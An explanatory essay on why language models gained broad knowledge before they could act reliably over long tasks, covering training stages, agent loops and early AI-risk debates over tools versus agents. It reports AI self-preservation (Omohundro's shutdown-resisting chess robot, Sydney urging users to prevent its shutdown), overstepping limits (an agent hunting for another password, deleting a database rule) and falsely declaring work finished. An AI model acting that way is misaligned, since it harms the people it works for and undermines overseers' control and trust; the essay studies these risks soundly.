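# Why language models gained broad knowledge before they could act reliably over long periods, and what that order means for AI risk

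## Knowing, planning and acting over long periods

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, hold a conversation and write computer code. Between 2020 and 2025, these models became knowledgeable about almost every field that people write about, but they stayed unreliable at work that takes a skilled person several days and goes wrong a few times along the way. More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) from evidence that had appeared before December 2025. It reports that by then the leading systems passed professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answered PhD-level science questions as well as specialists did. It also reports that most experts agreed AI could not carry out a multi-day project independently.

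Language models gained broad knowledge years before they could act reliably over long periods, whereas much of the earlier writing about AI risk had pictured a machine with both abilities. The gap changes which risks to worry about and when. For example, if a model can only explain how to break into a computer network, a person still has to carry out the break-in.

### From predicting text to answering questions

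Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the model a very large body of text, cut into short chunks called tokens, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns a good deal of chemistry and French without being taught either as a subject, because both help it predict text such as chemistry textbooks and French newspapers. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) likens the finished model to a sophisticated autocomplete feature and adds that it does not store its training text as a database would.

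The result is a base model, which is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since many documents on the web are lists of questions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally unsuited to specific practical uses until developers adapt them through further training, called post-training.

OpenAI researchers set out an influential recipe for that further training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, a base model, and first trained it on examples of good answers. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that this step is still next-word training, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of dialogues. Next, people judged which of the model's answers they preferred, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their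 preferences. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score for the result and changes to score higher. The reward model provided these scores. The resulting InstructGPT models had GPT-3's architecture and differed from it only in this extra training on human data.

A later kind of reinforcement learning replaces the learned judge with a program. It works on verifiable tasks, whose success a computer can check quickly, such as code that must pass tests or a sum with a known answer. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this sort of training, that example answers teach form, preference training teaches taste, and scoring by a program teaches judgment. Developers have also trained models, called reasoning models or thinking models, to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

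The 2022 training recipe made models far more useful, but it rewarded good individual replies and never required a model to work on one task for several hours.

### The loop that makes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops, so it cannot keep a piece of work going. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal without a person directing each step. To build one, engineers surround a language model with ordinary software called a scaffold (often called a harness), which gives the model tools, stores its notes and calls it again after each action.

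In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains the loop that drives Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The software first assembles a long text containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the surroundings (such as which folder the agent is working in) and the user's request. The model reads this text and produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model, and the cycle repeats. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

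In this arrangement, only the text carries over from one model call to the next. The text keeps growing, but every model has a context window, a limit on how much it can take in and write in a single call. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the software replaces the history with a shorter version. The agent loses whatever the shorter version leaves out, unless it has saved that information in a file or can find it again.

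The model also decides when to stop. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool request, even if that message says the work is finished when it is only half done. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists declaring the work finished too early among the typical failures, along with losing track of an earlier decision and drifting away from the original goal.

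### Five abilities in one database migration

Suppose a retailer wants to move its customer database from Oracle to PostgreSQL. An engineer asks a chat assistant how to do it and gets a page of sound advice within a minute. The page might include a fact few people outside the trade know, that Oracle treats empty text as a missing value while PostgreSQL does not. Because of this difference, searches that have worked for years may return different rows without any warning. The engineer then spends three days doing the migration.

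Now suppose the retailer gives an agent access to both systems on Monday morning and asks for a working shop by Wednesday evening. The facts and the advice are the same, but the job also requires abilities that the chat didn't test.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as information about the different kinds of step and how to combine them, planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Its example is an agent that books flights. The plan is short: check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, then choose by cost and travel time. Execution is much longer, because the agent has to look up each piece of information and combine it with everything it has found so far, for one flight after another, until it makes a booking.

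In the migration, the point about empty text is knowledge. Planning means copying the customers before the orders that refer to them, keeping the old system running until a comparison finds no differences between the two, and changing the plan when the agent discovers a nightly billing program that nobody had mentioned. Execution means migrating four hundred tables, one after another. If the agent mistypes a column name in table 212, that doesn't show that it lacks knowledge of databases. The same model would probably spot the mistake if someone showed it the line. Sinha and colleagues found this kind of failure in a much simpler setting. They gave models the plan and all the facts needed to keep a running total, and the models still made mistakes as the number of turns grew.

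Memory is the ability to have earlier information available when a later step needs it. On Monday the agent decides to store every time of day in Greenwich time. By Wednesday the scaffold has condensed Monday's history, and if the condensed version omits that decision, the sales reports may come out in local time and be inconsistent with everything else. A bigger context window doesn't necessarily fix this, because a system can have an enormous window and still start every session with no information from earlier ones. A scaffold that keeps good notes can also get a model with a short window through a long task. Chen and colleagues argue for distinguishing the length of text a model can attend to at once, the number of steps a task requires, and whether information from one step or session survives to a later one.

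Error recovery means noticing a mistake during a task and undoing it or working around it so that the task still succeeds. Suppose the copy of the orders table stops partway through Monday night. A good agent compares the row counts, sees the shortfall, finds the cause, clears the partial copy and restarts the copying. A bad agent sees an error message about a rule linking orders to customers, deletes the rule and carries on. The copy then finishes, but several thousand orders in it aren't linked to any customer.

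In the chat version, the engineer met all of these demands. A person who follows a model's advice carries out the steps, keeps track of what has happened and handles most of the recovery from errors, usually without thinking of this as a contribution. This is a large part of why chat assistants could look so close to replacing professionals while agents built on the same models kept failing.

The scaffold can make up for some of what the model lacks. It can rerun a failed command, keep a checklist or block the deletion of a database table, and Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. They also argue that success on a long task depends more on the loop's ability to catch and repair failures than on the quality of each step. That is a strong claim, and it is slightly at odds with their own list of open problems, which includes how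 much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the software around it. Any measurement of an agent measures the model and scaffold together, including the most common one, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

### Competence and goal-directedness

All five abilities are part of agency in the sense of competence at long tasks. Writers on AI risk also use "agency" to mean goal-directedness, a system's tendency to pursue an outcome as circumstances change. A system can have either one with very little of the other. A thermostat keeps returning a room to 20 degrees as the weather changes, but it can do nothing else. Payroll software completes a long chain of dependent steps every month, but if the bank's connection is down, it doesn't look for another way to pay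 the staff.

The finished database shows how competently the agent handled the migration, while the agent's response to obstacles shows how goal-directed it is. If its password expires partway through, it might stop and report the problem, or it might search somebody's files for another password.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second property separately from the first. They define it as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it like this:

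goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three to five. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some random error, so a careful builder would measure repeatedly and average. The researchers first tested how well each model estimated a block's height in a separate task, then predicted how tall a tower it would build if it took the same care in the larger one. The score is the fraction of the predicted gain over a random choice that the model achieves. If random pairs average 15 cm, the predicted height is 17 cm and the model's tower is 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 1 if it takes as much care in the larger task.

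Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in the spring of 2025. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead with only one measurement of each. In a harder task, the models had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment sometimes replaced their moves with random ones. Scores depended on how close each model came to what its abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they did no better than the others on this task, even though they were almost perfect at building a specified tower as a separate task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also built imperfect towers, but they scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

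These are toy tasks and, by late 2026, old models. The score also may not separate a lack of drive from ordinary execution errors under a heavier load. Everitt and colleagues did check that longer text alone could not explain the drop, and their logs suggest that the models nearly always identified the right approach. As they acknowledge, the test covers only the goal in the instructions. This limitation matters more for risk, because many of the worries concern goals that nobody gave the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour on assigned tasks reveals little about such goals, because a system with quite different aims may still be helpful whenever helpfulness serves them.

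Arguments about AI risk depend to different degrees on competence and goal-directedness. An AI system needs only competence to carry out a cyberattack from the first probe to the theft of files, because the attacker supplies the goal. To resist being switched off, a system also needs some tendency to protect an outcome against interference. Everitt and colleagues consider goal-directedness a key ingredient in accounts of AI systems that deceive people, gather resources or seek power. Evidence that agents finish longer tasks than they used to therefore bears directly on the risk of cyberattacks, but only partly on the risk that a system resists shutdown.

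### A short chronology

- 2020: OpenAI introduced GPT-3. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) credits models like it with making next-token prediction the dominant way to build language models.
- 2022: OpenAI described InstructGPT in March and released ChatGPT in November, which put a chat assistant in front of the general public.
- 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Within weeks enthusiasts were running it in loops such as AutoGPT, in the hope of getting an autonomous agent.
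- 2025: Coding agents became useful for everyday work. OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April, and Anthropic's Claude Code came out the same year. Agents could complete a variety of software tasks with limited supervision, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though simple errors could still derail a project with many steps.
- 2026: Developers set large teams of agents to work on single problems. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, the company released a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had stood open for roughly 90 years. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the scale of the effort as 10,000 agents and 88 hours, a little over three and a half days.

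## What earlier writers on AI risk expected

Earlier writers on AI risk disagreed about whether knowledge and agency would arrive together. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky included the pursuit of goals in what they meant by intelligence. Holden Karnofsky expected advanced AI to calculate and report by default, and people to act on the results. Joseph Carlsmith, writing after GPT-3, listed knowledge and agency as separate conditions.

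People who say that intelligence and agency go together may mean three different things. They may mean that a system can't become highly intelligent without being an agent. They may mean that agency emerges when developers train hard enough for intelligence, whether or not anyone wants it. Or they may only mean that people will build agents on purpose because agents are worth more. On the first view, a very knowledgeable system that isn't an agent shouldn't be possible. On the second, it will become an agent as training improves, and on the third, someone will soon turn it into one.

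### Goals in the definition

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot chooses actions by how much chess they lead to, it will try to stop people from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also copy itself onto other machines, take resources, and protect its goal from change. A book-loving system that let an arsonist change its goal, for example, might end up burning books, which is about the worst thing it could do by its present standards.

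Omohundro based his argument that powerful systems would behave like this on the expected utility theorem from economics. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. According to the theorem, an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising the average value of some score across the outcomes it considers possible. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, so Omohundro expected it to become a consistent maximiser.

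This argument covers only what goal-seeking systems do once they are powerful. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. A chat assistant that explains how to move a database, and does nothing else, hardly fits that definition. The argument leaves open whether someone could first build a very knowledgeable system of another kind.

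Yudkowsky (2006) came closer to the question in the draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in 2008. Yudkowsky thought people underrated AI because the word "intelligence" made them think of "book-smarts-in-a-box", a machine good at chess or abstract mathematics but poor at persuasion and long-term strategy. Yudkowsky pointed out that social skill and strategy also come from the brain, and that chimpanzees lack the intelligence to run a company. The chat models of 2023 roughly fit the description of book smarts in a box, although they were also fluent and often tactful. But Yudkowsky was warning about how far AI could eventually go, and a few years of models that knew a lot but were weak at long-term strategy don't refute that.

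The same chapter does separate capability from motive. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean it would want to. This distinction leaves aside whether a system wants anything at all. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal, is also about agents. Yudkowsky called even the split between capability and motive a human habit of thought and proposed a broader idea, the optimisation process, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. The result of such a process can be predictable even when its steps are not, just as a passenger may be unable to predict a single turn a local driver will take yet be confident that the car will reach the airport.

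Yudkowsky also replied to people who wanted an AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) quotes his reply that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to plan what to learn and pick a good answer out of all the possible ones. He was claiming outright that high intelligence requires something like agency.

### The debate of 2012

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, challenged this in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. One part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), begins with the example of Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick anybody.

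Karnofsky generalised this by distinguishing two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both first calculate, from a fixed set of data, which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose to build the tool. Karnofsky thought practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that a tool should therefore be the default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual work as well as people can. Karnofsky also thought Omohundro's paper had built the disputed premise into its definition of AI.

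Karnofsky's tool also differs from the "oracle" that the institute had discussed, because the tool has no goals that need to be contained. The institute pictured an oracle as an agent with its own goals, confined to a box and allowed only to answer questions.

Karnofsky anticipated several objections. Some people expected AGI to come from software that rewrites itself, which they thought would have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Others argued that a program may need to gather data to score plans well, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool can take its data as given and recommend collecting more. The objection that later events have best supported was that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky didn't deny this, but thought it called for security measures against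 reckless people, who were unlikely to apply a theory of benevolent AI.

West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, summarizes Yudkowsky's reply as two main points: a tool is hard to build, and it isn't obviously the way AGI should or will develop. Much of the difficulty is in getting the tool to explain its recommendations. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a search through billions of possible sequences, so the designers have to specify what counts as a good explanation. Suppose they ask for reports that turn out to be accurate, and a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the patient will certainly die soon. If the patient despairs and commits suicide, the disease is gone at no cost and the report was accurate. Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally makes suggestions, pointing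 out that cars change the fuel mix without consulting the driver.

Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, extended the point about reporting. The best plan for a large goal will probably be a string of obscure steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, and people can judge it only by the program's summary. A program with badly chosen standards for summaries could describe killing everyone as curing everyone. Armstrong saw one real advantage in a tool, which is that people carrying out a plan that began with a series of murders would notice and stop, so proposing such a plan would achieve nothing. But Armstrong still rated the tool only slightly safer than an agent. One commenter objected that Karnofsky had meant something far more transparent and less powerful than Armstrong's opaque superintelligence, which seems fair given the text of Karnofsky's proposal.

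Both positions have proved partly right for language models. In a coding agent such as Codex, calculation and action are separate, and a company can put a person between them, but it can also remove that person by changing a setting. Karnofsky's hope for transparency has held up less well, because a neural network doesn't produce a clear list of actions and scores that anyone can inspect.

Both sides also said little about whether an agent would be any good at acting. In Karnofsky's scheme, carrying out the chosen action is a single line, though for the retailer's database that step takes three days of work.

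### Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted possible systems into four types. An oracle only answers questions, so it would tell the retailer's engineer how to move the database. A genie carries out one high-level command, such as moving the database by Wednesday, and then waits for another. A sovereign pursues objectives on its own, possibly very long-range ones, such as keeping the whole business running. A tool is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", according to a definition that a reader quotes in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16* (2014).

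Bostrom therefore clearly considered AI that had knowledge but did not act independently. He presents the four types as options for a designer, though, and considers which would be easiest to control. As Grace summarises the chapter, Bostrom thought that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI, and that each type could more or less imitate the others. ChatGPT, released in 2022, was roughly an oracle. Turning the same kind of model into a genie that could be left alone with a three-day job took years longer than Bostrom's view would suggest. But he was discussing superintelligent systems, and for those, going from oracle to genie may still turn out to be quick.

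Bostrom had a separate worry about tools. If a program searches an enormous number of possible plans for the one that best meets some criterion, and the search is strong enough, the winning plan may involve deceiving people or seizing resources, even though nobody gave the program such an aim. A participant in the reading group took Bostrom to mean that a strong enough search more or less amounts to a goal. Another answered that an ordinary problem-solving program is transparent enough to rule this out, and that only opaque methods such as neural networks, which developers went on to use, could produce an agent by accident.

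### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2016) accepted that tool AIs were possible but argued that they would lose out to agent AIs. The essay gives one economic reason and one based on how machines learn.

The economic reason is that people are slow. Suppose a human check takes up half the time of every decision in a trading system. If engineers make everything else instantaneous, the system still runs only twice as fast. In general, if *h* is the share of the time that people take up, improving the machine can't speed up the whole system by more than a factor of 1/*h*. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for more of the delay, and an owner with competitors has a growing reason to remove the check. People may also stop adding much to the quality of decisions. In "advanced chess", where human players use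 chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Branwen writes that by around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

The argument from learning is more ambitious. An agent can choose which examples to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. Choices like these can reduce the data needed. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as its results are clear often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial needs. An agent can also do everything a tool does, by taking no action except to answer. So the best agent should be at least as intelligent as the best tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting helps and when it doesn't. That condition matters a good deal for tasks that last for days, because each attempt is long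 and expensive.

Branwen uses "action" broadly enough to include the attention mechanism, which determines how much weight a network gives each piece of its input. Every GPT model has one, so by that standard GPT-3 was already somewhat agentic, though nobody could have left it to do an afternoon's work. The argument from learning may well be right about which systems will eventually perform best, but it didn't predict that the most broadly knowledgeable systems of the early 2020s would get their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text.

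### Carlsmith's three conditions

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gave the case for non-agents a more elaborate form. Drexler suggested that advanced AI could consist of many services, each built for its own task, with no general agent among them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took this possibility seriously and tried to state the case for concern without assuming it away. It concerns systems that meet three conditions:

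- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

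A system can easily meet one condition and miss another. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, can plan, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. Carlsmith also considers a system like GPT-3 that receives the opening words of an excellent business plan and writes the rest. Generating this plan counts as agentic planning only if the system chose the words to promote some objective of its own.

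The conditions aren't quite independent. Carlsmith defines strategic awareness as a feature of the models a system plans with, so knowledge about power counts only once the system uses it to plan. A chat model could know a great deal about how coups happen and still not meet this condition. A system that works unreliably over long periods can also fail the capability condition, which requires it to automate the tasks more or less fully.

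The argument requires all three ingredients in the same system by 2070, but it has no premise about the order in which they arrive. The several years in which models were knowledgeable but couldn't finish a project therefore don't count against it, though a permanent gap would have. Carlsmith also noted that training on large amounts of internet text seemed a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. If knowledge comes first, a system that starts planning will already have a great deal of knowledge to use, a possibility known as a planning overhang.

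In reply to Drexler, Carlsmith pointed out that parts that aren't agents can combine to form one. A chief executive's planning, for example, could be automated with four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and the last divides the chosen plan into jobs for other systems. Together they act as an agent trying to raise the company's earnings, although none of them does so alone. Developers later made a habit of building agents from a language model and ordinary software, so his concern looks reasonable.

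### What happened to each claim

Yudkowsky's claim that high intelligence requires agency has proved the least accurate, at least at the level of intelligence that exams measure. The models of 2025 could pass professional exams but could not carry out a multi-day project on their own. Carlsmith had already warned that arguments of the form "humans use this ability for that task, so AI will need it too" had often been wrong.

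One reasonable defence of Yudkowsky is that producing a model that answers well took optimisation towards a narrow target, which training provided. But this defence drops the conclusion that the finished model needs goals in order to think. Branwen's weaker claim, that the best agent will be more intelligent than the best tool, looks much better. A large team of agents produced OpenAI's proof about fluid motion, which nobody had got by putting one question to a chat assistant.

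The evidence is mixed on whether training for intelligence produces agency as a by-product. Bostrom's point about strong search is one form of the claim that it does. Carlsmith considered the claim plausible but gave more weight to the usefulness of agents. He also described a related route, which he credits to a conversation with Richard Ngo. Developers who want a system that learns new tasks from very little data may find it most efficient to train a general planner first and adapt it afterwards. They would then end up with agents even for jobs that don't need them.

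Some agent-like behaviour did come out of training on text. Branwen added a note to the essay saying that the danger of planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at playing the part of an agent. In early 2023 Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to talk users into preventing its shutdown. But playing a character who wants something is very different from pursuing it for a week, and models gained the ability to do long tasks largely because developers deliberately worked on it. It is harder to say whether heavy training on long tasks also gives models objectives that nobody intended, and the success of coding agents doesn't answer that question.

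The prediction that people would build agents because agents are profitable has held up far better than the others. Branwen made it the centre of the economic argument. Carlsmith gave it more weight than any other reason to expect agents, and wrote that he would be substantially comforted if such systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. People tried to turn GPT-4 into an agent almost as soon as they had it, and developers have kept trying since. But strong demand for agents is not enough to predict when they will start to work, since the people who built AutoGPT wanted a working agent just as much as the people who used Claude Code two years later.

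### The 2023 retrospective

In April 2023, less than a month after GPT-4 came out, Ben West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which side of the 2012 debate over tool AI had been right. JP Addison replied that both had been "fairly wrong". In Addison's view, a single model had turned out to be far more general, and useful for many more things, than supporters of tool AI would have predicted. It was also extremely non-agentic, and Addison was surprised that so much general ability could come without agency. Addison gave Karnofsky some credit for arguing that AI needn't be an agent, but still expected agents to come later.

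Other readers disagreed about how to score the tool versus agent prediction. The commenter Habryka thought "extremely non-agentic" went too far for models that predict what people write, since people are fairly agentic, and brought up Sydney. RobertM thought the distinction between tools and agents was itself confused, because a system that can find plans for steering events towards a narrow target is dangerous whether or not it can act, and somebody on the internet will connect it to the world if its developers don't. On the LessWrong copy of *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* (2023), one reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Branwen was winning in the end.

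Another reader there discussed what sort of agent people would get, which the argument over tools had mostly left out. In an older illustration of the risk, Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom has to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because it keeps pouring to maximise the probability that the cauldron is full. ChatGPT doesn't take requests in this way and generally applies a fair amount of common sense to them. The reader thought that such a large difference from the picture of only six years earlier should give people some pause, but added that it was no reason to be complacent about deception or the pursuit of power.

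The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took the firmest position in the forum discussion. Kokotajlo wrote that the default path led to the kind of agents the Singularity Institute had worried about, and that avoiding them would take coordination. Kokotajlo would accept having been very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people in the loop or to keep learning while in use, and a coordinated slowdown wasn't the reason.

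The five years end in April 2028. It is still unclear whether current systems count as learning while in use, since an agent such as Codex saves its experience as text without changing the model's weights. But Kokotajlo loses only if every part of the description holds, and the part about long series of actions is already false, because agents now make hundreds of tool calls on a single request.

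## Why training on text gives knowledge first

Participants in the 2012 debate treated knowledge and agency as things a designer could combine or keep apart. For language models, a lot depended on the training text, which contains a great deal of what people know but much less of what they did to find it out or to finish a piece of work.

### What next-word prediction rewards

A language model might have to predict the next word of this invented sentence: "She had eaten home-canned beans on Sunday, by Monday she was seeing double and could hardly swallow, and the doctor sent for the antitoxin against ..." A model that had learned only English grammar could predict a noun, but thousands would fit. A model that had also learned which diseases doctors treat with an antitoxin could narrow the list to diphtheria, tetanus, botulism and a few others. The beans and the double vision point to botulism.

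Pretraining scores every such guess. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its penalty is −log₂ *p* bits. When that word is "botulism", the penalty is about 10 bits if the model gave it one chance in a thousand, 1.6 bits for one chance in three, and 0.15 bits for nine chances in ten. (Real models predict tokens, so a long word may take several guesses.) A model that learns some medicine gets a much lower average penalty across millions of sentences about illness.

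The same penalty trains the model to match style, because the story would continue in different words in a hospital's case notes than in a Victorian novel. It also trains the model to follow an argument. If the next sentence begins "But her husband ate the same beans and is perfectly well, so", a good prediction has to cast some doubt on the beans as the cause.

Models get this feedback on every word of an enormous amount of text. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. He calculates that the weights of its 70-billion-parameter version come to about 0.07 bits per token of training text, far too little to store the text itself. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, compares what the model retains to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. He thinks pretraining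 also produces general methods of problem-solving, such as the ability to pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the input. So prediction teaches more than facts, but only what helps a model predict text that people have written.

### What text leaves out

Suppose the retailer's engineer writes in a blog post that the team moved four hundred database tables in three days and that empty text caused some trouble. The engineer probably leaves out the afternoon spent on a wrong theory, the commands that failed, and the decision to give up on one approach and restore a backup. The post covers three days of work and takes four minutes to read. A model that learns to predict posts like this will learn about databases and how engineers describe a success.

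Software projects keep better records than most work, yet they have the same gap. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) discusses pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit to a shared project. A pull request shows which files changed, but not how the programmer found them among thousands, what they read before editing, or how a failed test led to the next attempt. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that even there, backtracking and verification were infrequent.

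Text also leaves out most of the results of the writer's actions. An advice column rarely reports whether the reader took the advice, and a model that learns from the column has given no advice itself. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a subtler problem, called a delusion, which arises when a system acts by predicting what an expert would do next. In case notes, a doctor's order for botulism antitoxin is good evidence of botulism, because the doctor has examined the patient. But if a model writes the order on a guess and then reads it as it would read a doctor's, it becomes more confident in the diagnosis without having learned anything about the patient. This can happen only when the expert had information that the model lacks, and according to the paper, many uses will probably avoid serious harm from it.

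None of these omissions is complete. People post failed commands on help forums, keep diaries of expeditions and argue for weeks in bug trackers. Web training data therefore includes many mistakes and recoveries, but they are a small and scattered part of it, and few records follow one piece of work from beginning to end.

### Putting the missing steps back

If omissions in the text are part of the problem, adding the missing steps should help, even with no change to the training method. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, 2, 3, 5 and 7 make 40 as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2). The researchers trained two small models from scratch on the same 500,000 problems, one using only perfect solutions and the other using the searches of simple solving programs written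 out as text, including dead ends. Only 57% of those searches reached the target.

The model trained on perfect solutions solved 26% of new problems, and the one trained on messy searches solved 51%. Both learned by predicting the next token. The problems came from a toy game with short, formal steps, but the result is fairly clean evidence that a predictor can learn to back up and try again if its training text shows how.

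Evidence from ordinary text is less clear-cut. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. They used GPT-4o-mini to add the missing background and reasoning to mathematical web pages, then continued training a model of about a billion parameters on the expanded text. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 5.7% for a model trained on the raw pages. Some of that gain may come from using a stronger model to write the training text, since pages merely paraphrased in a step-by-step style already gave 19.4%. A small model that wrote the missing thoughts itself also improved over at least three rounds.

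*Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to whole software projects. A language model generated a plausible history for each of about 300,000 finished projects, including a plan, the order in which the files were written and the reasoning behind each one. Training on these histories reportedly improved coding and agent skills, but the gains over raw code were small on tests of finding information in long documents. On one test at the longest length, the score was 61.8, compared with 61.0 for raw code and 58.1 for histories with less polished reasoning. Generated histories can only be as realistic as the model can make them, and these cover only projects that were finished.

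Real records of agents at work avoid that problem, and by 2026 developers were adding them in bulk during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. daVinci-Dev combined 68.6 billion tokens of reconstructed pull requests with 3.1 billion tokens from agents that edited real code and saw real test results, including failures. After further training, its largest model fixed 58.5% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test built from real software projects. This beat an earlier open recipe that used about twice as much mid-training text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 39 billion tokens from over a million agent runs containing 30 million tool calls.

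That is still only about one token for every 400 in Llama 3's training text. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes suitable records as scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks, and *No Second Run* (2026) sets a goal of hundreds of billions of tokens. Developers got the knowledge free from what people had written to each other on the web. They have had to produce most of the records of sustained work themselves, and they needed fairly capable agents before they could do it.

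### The order in evolution

Animals acquired these abilities in roughly the reverse order. Fossils of animals that moved about and fed go back roughly 550 million years. A modern roundworm with 302 neurons can follow a smell to food, back away from something harmful, and keep searching when the food runs out. Nobody knows when language began, but estimates range from about 100,000 years ago to several hundred thousand or more. Writing is a little over 5,000 years old. Language models began with writing, mostly text that people have put on the web since the 1990s.

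The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out this difference in age in *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he writes that the sensory and motor parts of the brain have a billion years of experience of the world, and supposes that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old. A billion years is a high estimate, since it predates any undisputed animal fossil, but the argument would work just as well with half that.

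Sutton and Karpathy disagreed in 2025 about whether AI should follow the same order. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, wants to begin with what animals do. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton points out that squirrels don't go to school and calls language a "small veneer" on top of trial and error. He thinks someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

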